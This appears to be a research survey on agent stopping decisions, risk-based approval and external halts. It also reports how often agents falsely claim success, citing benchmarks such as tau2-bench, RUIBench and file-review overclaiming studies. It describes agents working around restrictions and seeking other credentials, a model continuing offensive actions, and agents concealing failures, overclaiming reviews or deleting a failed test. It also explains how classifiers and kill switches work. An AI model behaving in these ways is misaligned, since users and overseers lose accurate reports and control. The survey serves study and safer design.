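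In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can estimate how much budget they still need. They recorded runs by five models on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management, then replayed each run to the model that produced it, one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to give a range for the budget it still needed or declare that it would not finish the task within its budget.

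In every environment, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Although these warnings came late, ending a run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most but also raised the most false alarms. These savings come from replayed runs and don't subtract the tokens used to ask the model for an estimate at every turn, so a live system would save less.

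Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at telling feasible from impossible runs on the puzzles from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the cost was harder, and even after further training, its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time.

### Recognising an impossible task

An agent can recognize that a task is impossible without failing at it repeatedly. If the task requires a refund and the agent has no refund tool, checking its list of tools should be enough. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 such tasks. They recorded how three strong models solved each original task, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible.

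Cheng and colleagues told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. For airline and retail customer service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate was 99.1%. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. An agent that continues may also hide the problem and report success.

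An agent that refused every task would correctly reject all the impossible ones, so developers must also count the feasible tasks that an agent abandons. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that correctly identified all 14 impossible tasks in a set of 50. But the agent also gave up on a feasible task that earlier runs had completed, after finding that two photo-editing programs were missing.

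In other cases, the evidence appears only once work has begun. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes between tasks that the agent can recognise as impossible from the instructions or starting state and "traps", where an input looks usable but hides an obstacle. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also notes that the reason to stop may emerge only when the agent uses tools. A single check at the start would miss these cases.

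*CURA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, instructs the planner to record why it suspects that a task is impossible, but still write a plan. The executor then tries the plan, and confirms that the task is impossible only if the attempt can't succeed. In the worked example, a warning that lowered the prior from 80% to 30% would make the agent give up after two failures instead of 12.

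## When should an agent stop because the next action is risky?

A failed repair attempt may waste 50 cents, but one tool call that refunds the wrong customer can cost hundreds of dollars. An agent therefore needs a rule that applies before a risky call runs. The rule usually pauses the run instead of ending it, so that a person or another program can approve or refuse the call.

### What a pause is worth

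Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the interruption. The agent should pause when

p × L × r > c.

Suppose an airline's agent is about to issue the $686 refund, and there is a 5% chance that the customer isn't entitled to it. A perfect reviewer would save the airline 0.05 × $686 = $34.30 on average. If interrupting a staff member costs $2 of their time, the agent should pause, even if the chance of error is only 0.3%.

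Human reviewers can miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the testers were shown one clearly dangerous command, which they refused only 13.6% of the time. They refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A classifier, here a language model that decides whether to block a command, stopped 89% of the same commands.

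The loss also depends on whether the airline can undo the mistake. Suppose it can recover nine out of ten mistaken refunds, spending $10 of staff time on each. The average loss is then 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $686 = $77.60. The table shows what one review would save on average, before subtracting its cost. The catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with commands, so they only illustrate what might happen with refunds.

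| Reviewer | Errors caught | Saving if the refund is irreversible | Saving if the airline can usually recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $34.30 | $3.88 |
| Classifier | 89% | $30.53 | $3.45 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $5.83 | $0.66 |
| Tester after 50 requests | 5% | $1.72 | $0.19 |

For an irreversible refund, a $2 interruption is worth it early in the session but not after 50 requests. If the airline can usually get the money back, neither human reviewer saves enough to justify the interruption, and checking after the refund makes more sense. The classifier is worth using in both cases because it uses only a few tokens per call and doesn't interrupt anyone.

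The formula leaves out the cost of refusing correct refunds. If the reviewer refuses 2% of them and each refusal costs $20 in further calls from the customer, each pause costs $0.38 more. The cost of waiting for an answer can be much higher, especially overnight.

### Errors in steps that change something

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined which of an agent's steps matter most, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. The paper divided tool calls into those that change something, such as cancelling a booking, and those that only look something up. Calls that change something made up 14–18% of all steps.

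For each run, the researchers counted how many more or fewer state-changing calls and lookups the agent made than in a successful run of the same task. Each extra or missing state-changing call cut the odds of success by 87–96% on the airline tasks and by 55–92% on the retail tasks, depending on the model. Each extra or missing lookup cut the odds by 1–19%. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, one extra state-changing call would lower a 70% chance of success to about 23%, while one extra lookup would lower it to 69%.

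Part of this gap arises because τ-bench scores a run mainly by the final contents of the database. An extra cancellation almost guarantees failure, while an extra lookup doesn't change the database. The measure also counts calls without checking whether they were right, so an agent that refunds the wrong card but makes the usual number of changes has a deviation of zero. The result is still a good reason to focus review on calls that change the database, since a live airline also cares about what ends up there.

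Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard called SABER. When the agent proposes a state-changing call, a second model describes the call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. In the paper's example, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules forbid, and the agent tries to cancel the booking instead. The confirmation request lets the customer refuse. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before such calls and filters old material out of the agent's context.

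The table shows success rates without and with SABER on a version of τ-bench in which the researchers had corrected wrong answers and vague instructions.

| Model | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

The weakest model gained the most. In a separate test with Qwen on the airline tasks, the reminder alone raised the success rate from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmation alone raised it to 68.7%, and using both raised it to 78.7%. On the retail tasks, each worked slightly better alone than the two did together. A developer should try the reminder first, because it makes errors less likely without interrupting anyone.

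Claude Sonnet 4 played the customers in these tests. Unlike a simulated customer, a real one might get tired of confirmation requests and approve them without reading. A customer about to receive $686 by mistake also has little reason to object, so the airline needs its own staff or software to check whether the refund is allowed. Approval from the customer or the airline only lets the call run, and a separate check is needed to confirm that the refund went through.

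### Rules that stand in for the calculation

An agent rarely knows p, and its own estimate is a poor substitute because of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found. If an agent put the chance of a wrong refund at 0.2% when it was really 5%, it would calculate a saving of $1.37 and go ahead without asking. Developers therefore rely on features of the action that software can check.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Its more than twenty default rules block actions such as mass-deleting stored data, switching off logs and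 releasing software to the public without review.

A list of dangerous commands isn't enough, because the danger often depends on where the agent runs them. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, points out that resetting a database can be routine during development and catastrophic in a live service. Claude Code's classifier takes some of this context into account. For example, it receives the current state of the project's files before it evaluates a command that could discard unsaved work.

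For payments, a developer can turn the formula into a money limit. The agent should ask for approval when the amount exceeds

c / (p × r).

If an interruption costs $2 and the chance of error is 5%, the limit is $40 for a perfect reviewer, $294 for one who catches 13.6% of errors, and $800 for one who catches 5%. The limit should therefore be higher when reviewers are careless, but it is usually better to improve the review. The limit should also apply to the total refunded on a reservation, because ten mistaken refunds of $68.60 cost as much as one of $686.

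Other rules depend on whether the user authorized the action. Claude Code's classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier blocks this because the user never identified that job, which might belong to someone else. In another example, an agent hit an access error and started searching for other credentials when it should have asked for permission. By the same standard, a customer who asks an airline to "sort out my booking" hasn't authorized a cancellation.

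The hardest part is judging whether the user authorized the action. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

When the classifier blocks a call, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is available. These limits let the agent keep working after an occasional false alarm. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, so ending the run at the first block would cut most long jobs short. An agent would make about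 5,000 calls, on average, before reaching twenty false alarms. Three in a row would almost never happen by chance, though an agent that keeps retrying similar calls could reach that limit quickly.

### Do agents stop on their own?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. The agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On those complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary of the study on a forum run by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers.

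Few of these stops were about risk. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of stops, and requests for approval for 11%. Claude itself classified the reasons. The study didn't measure whether Claude stopped at the right moments, and an agent that asks many design questions could still delete the wrong file without asking.

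Hu and colleagues tested what agents do when a project contains a hazard. They gave 13 models 716 tasks in isolated copies of software projects. Some projects contained malicious instructions, and others contained a warning that the requested action was unsafe. In a third group, the agent could choose between a safe method and a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database instead of changing one part of it. The right response was to use the safe method, ask for confirmation or stop. Even the best model caused a harmful violation in more than 54% of runs, and no model completed more than 31.0% of the tasks safely. Every task contained a hazard, so violations were far more frequent than a developer would see in everyday work.

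Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In another type of case, it submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but the cases show that an agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around.

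Recognizing the danger doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the exercise wasn't a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still carried out offensive actions.

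### Approving without reading

If agents don't reliably stop themselves, one remedy is to require a person's approval for every action. The main objection is that people who receive many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone isn't strong evidence that users have stopped reading, because careful readers would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe.

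The experiment with the 1,053 testers is better evidence, since each tester received one command that they should have refused. It may still exaggerate the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and a developer whose database was at risk might read more carefully. Also, Anthropic ran the study in support of its own product.

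Anthropic lets the classifier review most actions, and this became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In the experiment, the classifier alone caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so adding routine human review would have raised the total only to 943.

Data from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

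Another option is to ask people about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those plan rejections probably reflect taste, but they suggest that people do read plans.

Anthropic also argues that people can supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in when necessary. New users used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40% and also interrupted more often. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval for every action. That conclusion is reasonable for programming, where users can undo most mistakes, but it suits refunds poorly because the money may be gone before anyone can interrupt.

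The objection is much weaker if the agent asks only about actions that nobody can undo. Claude classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers as irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls would ask about four times, and a reviewer would have time to read each request. If the agent had to ask about every state-changing call, it would ask about 80 times at the rate that Cuadron and colleagues found. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

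### Halts from outside the run

A company sometimes has to stop a running agent without relying on the agent or its harness to cooperate. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, describes the other safeguards around this system, including isolated test environments and monitoring.

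凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a halt works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from its model, the server checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses the request.

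The delay can reach 35 seconds because servers keep temporary copies of these permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it recovers. OpenAI would rather risk stopping good work than lose control of a dangerous job. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, but not its public services, which have separate arrangements.

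Cutting off a model's output doesn't cancel the calls it has already made. An agent that makes a call every five seconds could make seven more before the halt takes effect, and any refund among them would still go through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that acts earlier. When a model in the company's own tests tries to break out of its environment, the classifier blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

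Even stopping promptly can do harm if the agent has made only one of two linked changes. If the airline's agent cancels the old flight and then loses access to its model before booking the new one, the customer has no flight. The agent should get approval for both changes before making the first. Better still, the airline could give it a single tool that either completes both changes or leaves the reservation as it was.

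## How often do agents report success that did not happen?

Approvals and emergency stops limit what an agent can do, but they don't prevent it from telling a customer that a refund went through when it didn't. Published rates of false reports range from under 1% to about three quarters of runs. Much of that spread comes from which tasks researchers choose and what they count.

Some studies measure false success, where the agent says it completed a task but the outside system shows it didn't. Others measure overclaims, where the agent reports work that the transcript shows it didn't do. Suppose the airline's agent writes, "I checked the fare rules and refunded $686." If the refund exists but the agent never opened the fare rules, the message is only an overclaim, and the transcript is enough to show it. If the agent did both, but the payment service rejected the refund a minute after accepting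 it, the message is only a false success, and finding it requires checking with the payment service.

### Customer service

Advani's main data come from tau2-bench, which adds telecom customers to the airline and retail customers of its predecessor, τ-bench. The 9,876 runs cover eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those the agent claimed success in its closing message. These false claims occurred in 36% of failed runs, or 6% of all runs.

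A customer who reads "your refund has been processed" would instead want to know what share of such messages are false. If every successful run ended with a message like that, the share would be 616 out of 8,762, or 7%. It would be higher if some successful runs ended without one.

| | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failures | False successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
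| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The overall 6% therefore does not describe any of the three settings. Models also differed widely, with false successes making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

Advani labeled runs using a list of phrases, such as "successfully" and "has been", without comparing each claim with the matching record. If an agent cancels a booking it should have left alone, and truthfully says so, the run can count as a false success. A human reader who saw the full runs agreed with 92 of 100 false-success labels, so such cases are probably a minority.

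### Does an independent check explain the telecom result?

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently. If the agent says a phone is back online, the customer can look at the phone and object before the run ends.

The low telecom rate fits the idea that such checks suppress false success, but doesn't prove it. Telecom is the only setting of this kind in the data, and it had only 15 false successes. Besides the customer's role, its tasks also differ from those in the other settings, and agents failed half as often. Advani therefore presents the link as a hypothesis.

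The list of phrases may also fit telecom poorly, since several mention reservations, orders or refunds. That can't explain the whole gap, because even if every telecom message that Advani classed as ambiguous were a false success, the share would be about 21% of failures, still less than half the airline figure. A better test would run the same airline tasks twice, once with a customer who can look up the reservation and once with one who can't.

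### The 75.8% figure

Advani's highest figure comes from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, where agents falsely reported success in 75.8% of the failures counted. This figure has the narrowest base, since it covers only failed runs in which the agent wrote a status, and only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure.

Agents reported success in 2,014 of the 3,510 runs of those two designs. Of those reports, 1,425 were false, which is 71% of the success reports and 41% of all runs. Another 1,042 runs ended with no status. If all of those runs failed, false successes made up 49% of failures. The models include GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, so these figures are not a good guide to current agents.

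### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaims on tasks that agents could have completed. They asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief that stated the scope of the review. The tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Each collection contained one to four planted defects. The tools worked, and the files fitted within the context window of every proprietary model.

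A file counts as touched if the agent or one of its subagents received at least one line that appears in no other file in the collection, either by opening the file or through a search. Seeing the file's name in a directory listing does not count. This standard is lenient, because one such line from a 500-line file is enough.

The agent left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). For each of those runs, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classified what the agent had disclosed.

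| The agent... | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if the agent falsely claimed a complete review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. Agents gave misleading reports for 80.4% of incomplete reviews, which is 55% of all runs. The rate among incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

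In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. Other reports contained no false statements but were still misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them. Some reports on the same tasks were honest. Claude Opus 5, after reading 74 proofs line by line, described a group of 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

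Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file, probably because they read less. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hardest to find. But a user who knows about the gap can ask for another review.

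The 67.9% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Skipping files can also be sensible, for example when a search is enough to find every stored card number, and an agent that disclosed this would count as honest. The lenient standard, however, lowers the figure, because an agent that touched every file could claim to have read everything without being counted as overclaiming. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent covered less than half of the lines.

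### Robots that stop too soon

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 30 robot tasks, such as setting up dominoes or inserting a graphics card. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran on GPT-6 Astra. A run continued even after the agent reached the goal, and the agent had to declare completion or give up before it ran out of turns or time. A separate program scored the physical result but didn't give the agent the score.

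In simulation, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9%. These false claims occurred in about 25% of all Claude Code runs and 20% of all Codex runs. Both agents claimed completion in more than 90% of their runs, so a claim did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. About a quarter of Claude Code's claims and a fifth of Codex's were false.

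Bai and colleagues also tried checking each grasp and placement as it happened. Telling the agent about failed actions lowered the share of failed runs with a false claim of success from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16), and automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% (15 of 20). Each version had only 60 runs, and the retries lowered the share only because more runs failed. Checks on single actions can also miss a failed task, because a robot can place every domino without dropping it and still leave the row too widely spaced to fall.

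### Tasks that nobody could finish

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle in the way, such as a broken file reader. They define deception by comparing the final report R with the transcript τ:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Here g is the user's goal, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The condition holds when the report looks like a success but the transcript shows a failure. It doesn't require intent to deceive. An agent that makes up an answer counts as honest if it discloses that it did so.

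| Obstacle | What Guo and colleagues counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader is broken | No report of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the information | No report of the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Undisclosed use of the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | No report of the failure | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
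| The file doesn't exist online | No report of the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In 45% of runs where the file didn't exist, agents wrote a file themselves, saved it and presented it as the download.

These rates are high partly because the tasks could not be completed honestly, and partly because many of them required a fixed answer format, such as one choice from a list. An agent that may reply only with A, B, C or D cannot report that a file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2. A developer who needs a fixed format should therefore include a value for "could not complete".

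Telling agents in the prompt not to guess and to report any problem also helped. It lowered the share of failures that went unreported from 63.8% to 25.0% for the DeepSeek model and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-K2.

### Real sessions and system cards

Rates from ordinary use are much lower. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them, or about 170. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then listed the test conversion as complete. The 2% covers only severe cases, so it isn't directly comparable with benchmarks that count every false claim.

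AI companies publish some of their own measurements in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and for Claude Sonnet 5.

In a related test described by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 had to summarise a coding job from its finished transcript, which contained failures a user would probably miss, such as tests that didn't pass. It left the failures out 3.7% of the time.

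Claude Fable 5 did far worse in the file reviews, where it falsely claimed complete coverage in 39% of all runs and 74% of incomplete ones. The two results come from different models, but the tasks also differ. A failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, but an unopened file leaves no record, so the agent has to compare what it read with the full list of files to report the gap. A low rate of misreporting recorded failures is therefore weak evidence that an agent will notice work it never did.

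Newer models don't improve on every measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to say something false if it judges the harm to be low. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. But those flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, and Codex was running on Astra when it made its false claims in the robot tests.

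### The same results on a common base

The published percentages mostly describe failed or incomplete runs. The last column below converts them to shares of all runs.

| Study and setting | What counts as a false report | As published | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | Message claims success, final state is wrong | 45% and 47% of failures | 10% |
| Advani, telecom | Same | 3% of failures | 0.4% |
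| Advani, AppWorld | Agent writes "success", tests fail | 75.8% of failures with a status | 41% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Claim of a complete review with files untouched | 52.8% of incomplete reviews | 36% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same, or silence about the gap | 80.4% of incomplete reviews | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | Agent declares completion, robot has failed | 82.1% of failures | 25% |
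| Bai and colleagues, Codex | Same | 70.9% of failures | 20% |
| Guo and colleagues | Obstacle concealed | 54–76% of runs, by obstacle | 54–76% |
| Zhang | Severe misrepresentation | About 2% of sessions | About 2% |

An agent can falsely report success after a larger share of its failures and still make fewer false reports overall. When Bai and colleagues let Claude Code write short programs instead of issuing one robot action at a time, the share of failures it reported as successes rose from 71% to 86%. But it also failed less often, so the number of false reports fell from 27 to 19 in 90 runs. A company choosing between the two versions should prefer the one that made fewer false reports. The share of failures is more useful for judging whether an agent will admit that it has failed.

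### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Several things could cause false claims, and the best-supported is training. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of success, nothing for a false report that it catches, and h points for an honest report of partial work. If the grader catches a false report with probability d, the false report earns more on average whenever

1 − d > h.

If honest partial work earns a reward of 0.3, a false report of success earns more on average unless the grader catches more than 70% of false reports. A grader that reads only the final report will rarely catch that many.

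According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is the most direct evidence available of the cause, but it is one company's account of one model, and Smyth and colleagues didn't test it.

They also offer an explanation that doesn't require a careless grader. If the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports, then "finish the task" and "report the task as finished" earn the same reward every time. An agent that has learned the second goal instead of the first still does the work until it meets a long or tedious task. To fix this, the training would have to include tasks that the agent is likely to leave unfinished, because better grading wouldn't be enough.

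OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Test results suggest that this training doesn't transfer well to other situations. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always reported its failure when the requested file didn't exist, but concealed its failure in 72.5% of runs when the download tool was missing. When the later GPT-5.6 models left a file review incomplete, they gave a misleading report 93.6% of the time.

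*DecepEval*, a benchmark from October 2026, compares neutral instructions with ones that push the agent to report success, for example by warning that an honest report will lower its score. It reports more deception under pressure in all three of its tasks. But Guo and colleagues removed any explicit pressure from their instructions and still found high rates of deception.

### Errors that are easy to pass over

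Guo and colleagues suggest that agents also give too little weight to failures, because a message such as "file not found" is just another line of text in the transcript. In several of their runs, the log recorded that the search had found nothing, but the agent still gave a specific number.

The AppWorld results fit this explanation. Among failures with a status, 65% were false successes in the shopping app and 95% in the music app. Advani points out that shopping tasks require concrete changes, such as placing an order, so failure is easier to notice. Music tasks mostly involve reading, so an agent can go wrong without a visible error. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in other ways too.

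### Lost context

After context compression, an agent may report from a faulty summary. This can't be the main cause in the file reviews, because the untouched files never entered the context. The agent could only have forgotten which files remained.

In the robot tests, Bai and colleagues took the last camera images each agent had received before falsely claiming success and showed them to a model with a fresh context. That model recognised the failure in 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, it was the same model that had made the claim. The agents therefore often had evidence of the failure but didn't use it, perhaps because a long transcript obscured it or because they were biased towards finishing. These detection rates alone don't show how accurate the fresh model was, since a model that rejected every run would score 100%.

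Many agents also didn't make another observation before declaring completion. This was the case for 70% of these claims by Claude Code and 92% of those by Codex.

### Reports from subagents

An agent that delegates work may pass on a subagent's false claim. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

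Smyth and colleagues tested delegation directly in 1,200 further runs with six models. They required the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibited it in the other half. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Overall, misleading reports fell from 46% of runs to about 31%. Delegation helped the user on balance because it led to more reading. It can't be the root cause of misleading reports, since most incomplete reviews were misleading even when the agent worked alone.

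### Reasoning that talks the agent into success

More reasoning before the final message doesn't necessarily make the message more accurate. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning, had the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service data. In these cases, its reasoning typically explained why the requested action should have worked, and the agent then told the customer that it had. Advani didn't find the agent checking the records. Because this is only one model, the result doesn't show that reasoning causes false claims.

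Smyth and colleagues saw a similar error when they gave a model a single defective proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it first restated the faulty step correctly, without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model seems to have described the proof it expected instead of the one in the file. An airline agent could make the same mistake by describing what a refund call normally does without reading what this one returned.

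## Should the model's own signal end the run?

A false report of success does more harm when it also ends the run, because the agent gets no further turn to find the mistake. Many agent toolkits allow this to happen. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how 17 toolkits decide whether a run continues. In 13 of them, the decision normally depends on something the model outputs. In three, ordinary code decides, and one toolkit's documentation doesn't explain how a run normally ends. The sample consists of widely used toolkits and isn't random, so the count shows only that the design is common.

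### What counts as a stop signal

Many toolkits end a run at the first reply without a tool call. This rule is easy to build but ambiguous, because the harness can't distinguish between a question, a progress note and a closing message. In OpenHands, for example, a text reply with no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. An agent that sends such a reply halfway through the task therefore gets the same status as one that succeeded.

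Other toolkits give the model a completion tool, which can require a summary and a status so the model can report failure. A few harnesses instead look for a fixed phrase in the model's text. If the harness only checks whether the phrase appears, a message that quotes it to explain why the agent can't write it yet would also end the run.

A run can end without any signal from the model. Pipecat, a toolkit for voice agents, calls the model again only if the last tool returned something, so an empty search result can end the run.

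OpenDev, the terminal agent that Bui describes, has four exits:

1. The model replies without a tool call, and the last tool call didn't fail.
2. The model calls a completion tool with a summary and a status of success or failure.
3. The model stops after an error, and three messages suggesting how to recover haven't helped.
4. The run reaches its limit on iterations.

Before accepting the model's signal, the harness checks the agent's to-do list and any new messages from the user. If items are still open, it adds a reminder that lists them, and the model continues. The harness does this at most twice, then accepts the agent's decision to stop. In an early version without such limits, some reminders appeared on every pass and the agent got stuck responding to them.

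The to-do check catches forgotten work, but the agent maintains the list, so a ticked item is only the agent's claim that the work is done. If the agent ticks off "refund $686" because the payment service returned "accepted", the harness finds no open item and lets the run end.

### Do models know how far they have got?

A harness that lets the model end the run depends on the model correctly identifying whether work remains. Wang and colleagues tested this on tau2-bench's telecom tasks by adding one instruction, which required the model to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed.

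Before anyone looks at the model's tag, a program finds the true stage by starting a fresh copy of the simulated systems, replaying the conversation and its tool calls up to that message, and reading the resulting state. If the task's conditions hold, the true stage is "completed". If something has changed but the conditions don't yet hold, it is "partly done". If nothing has changed, the state doesn't show whether the agent is still gathering information or ready to act, so either tag counts as correct.

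The table shows how often four OpenAI models gave the correct tag.

| Model | Before any change | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after format correction | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
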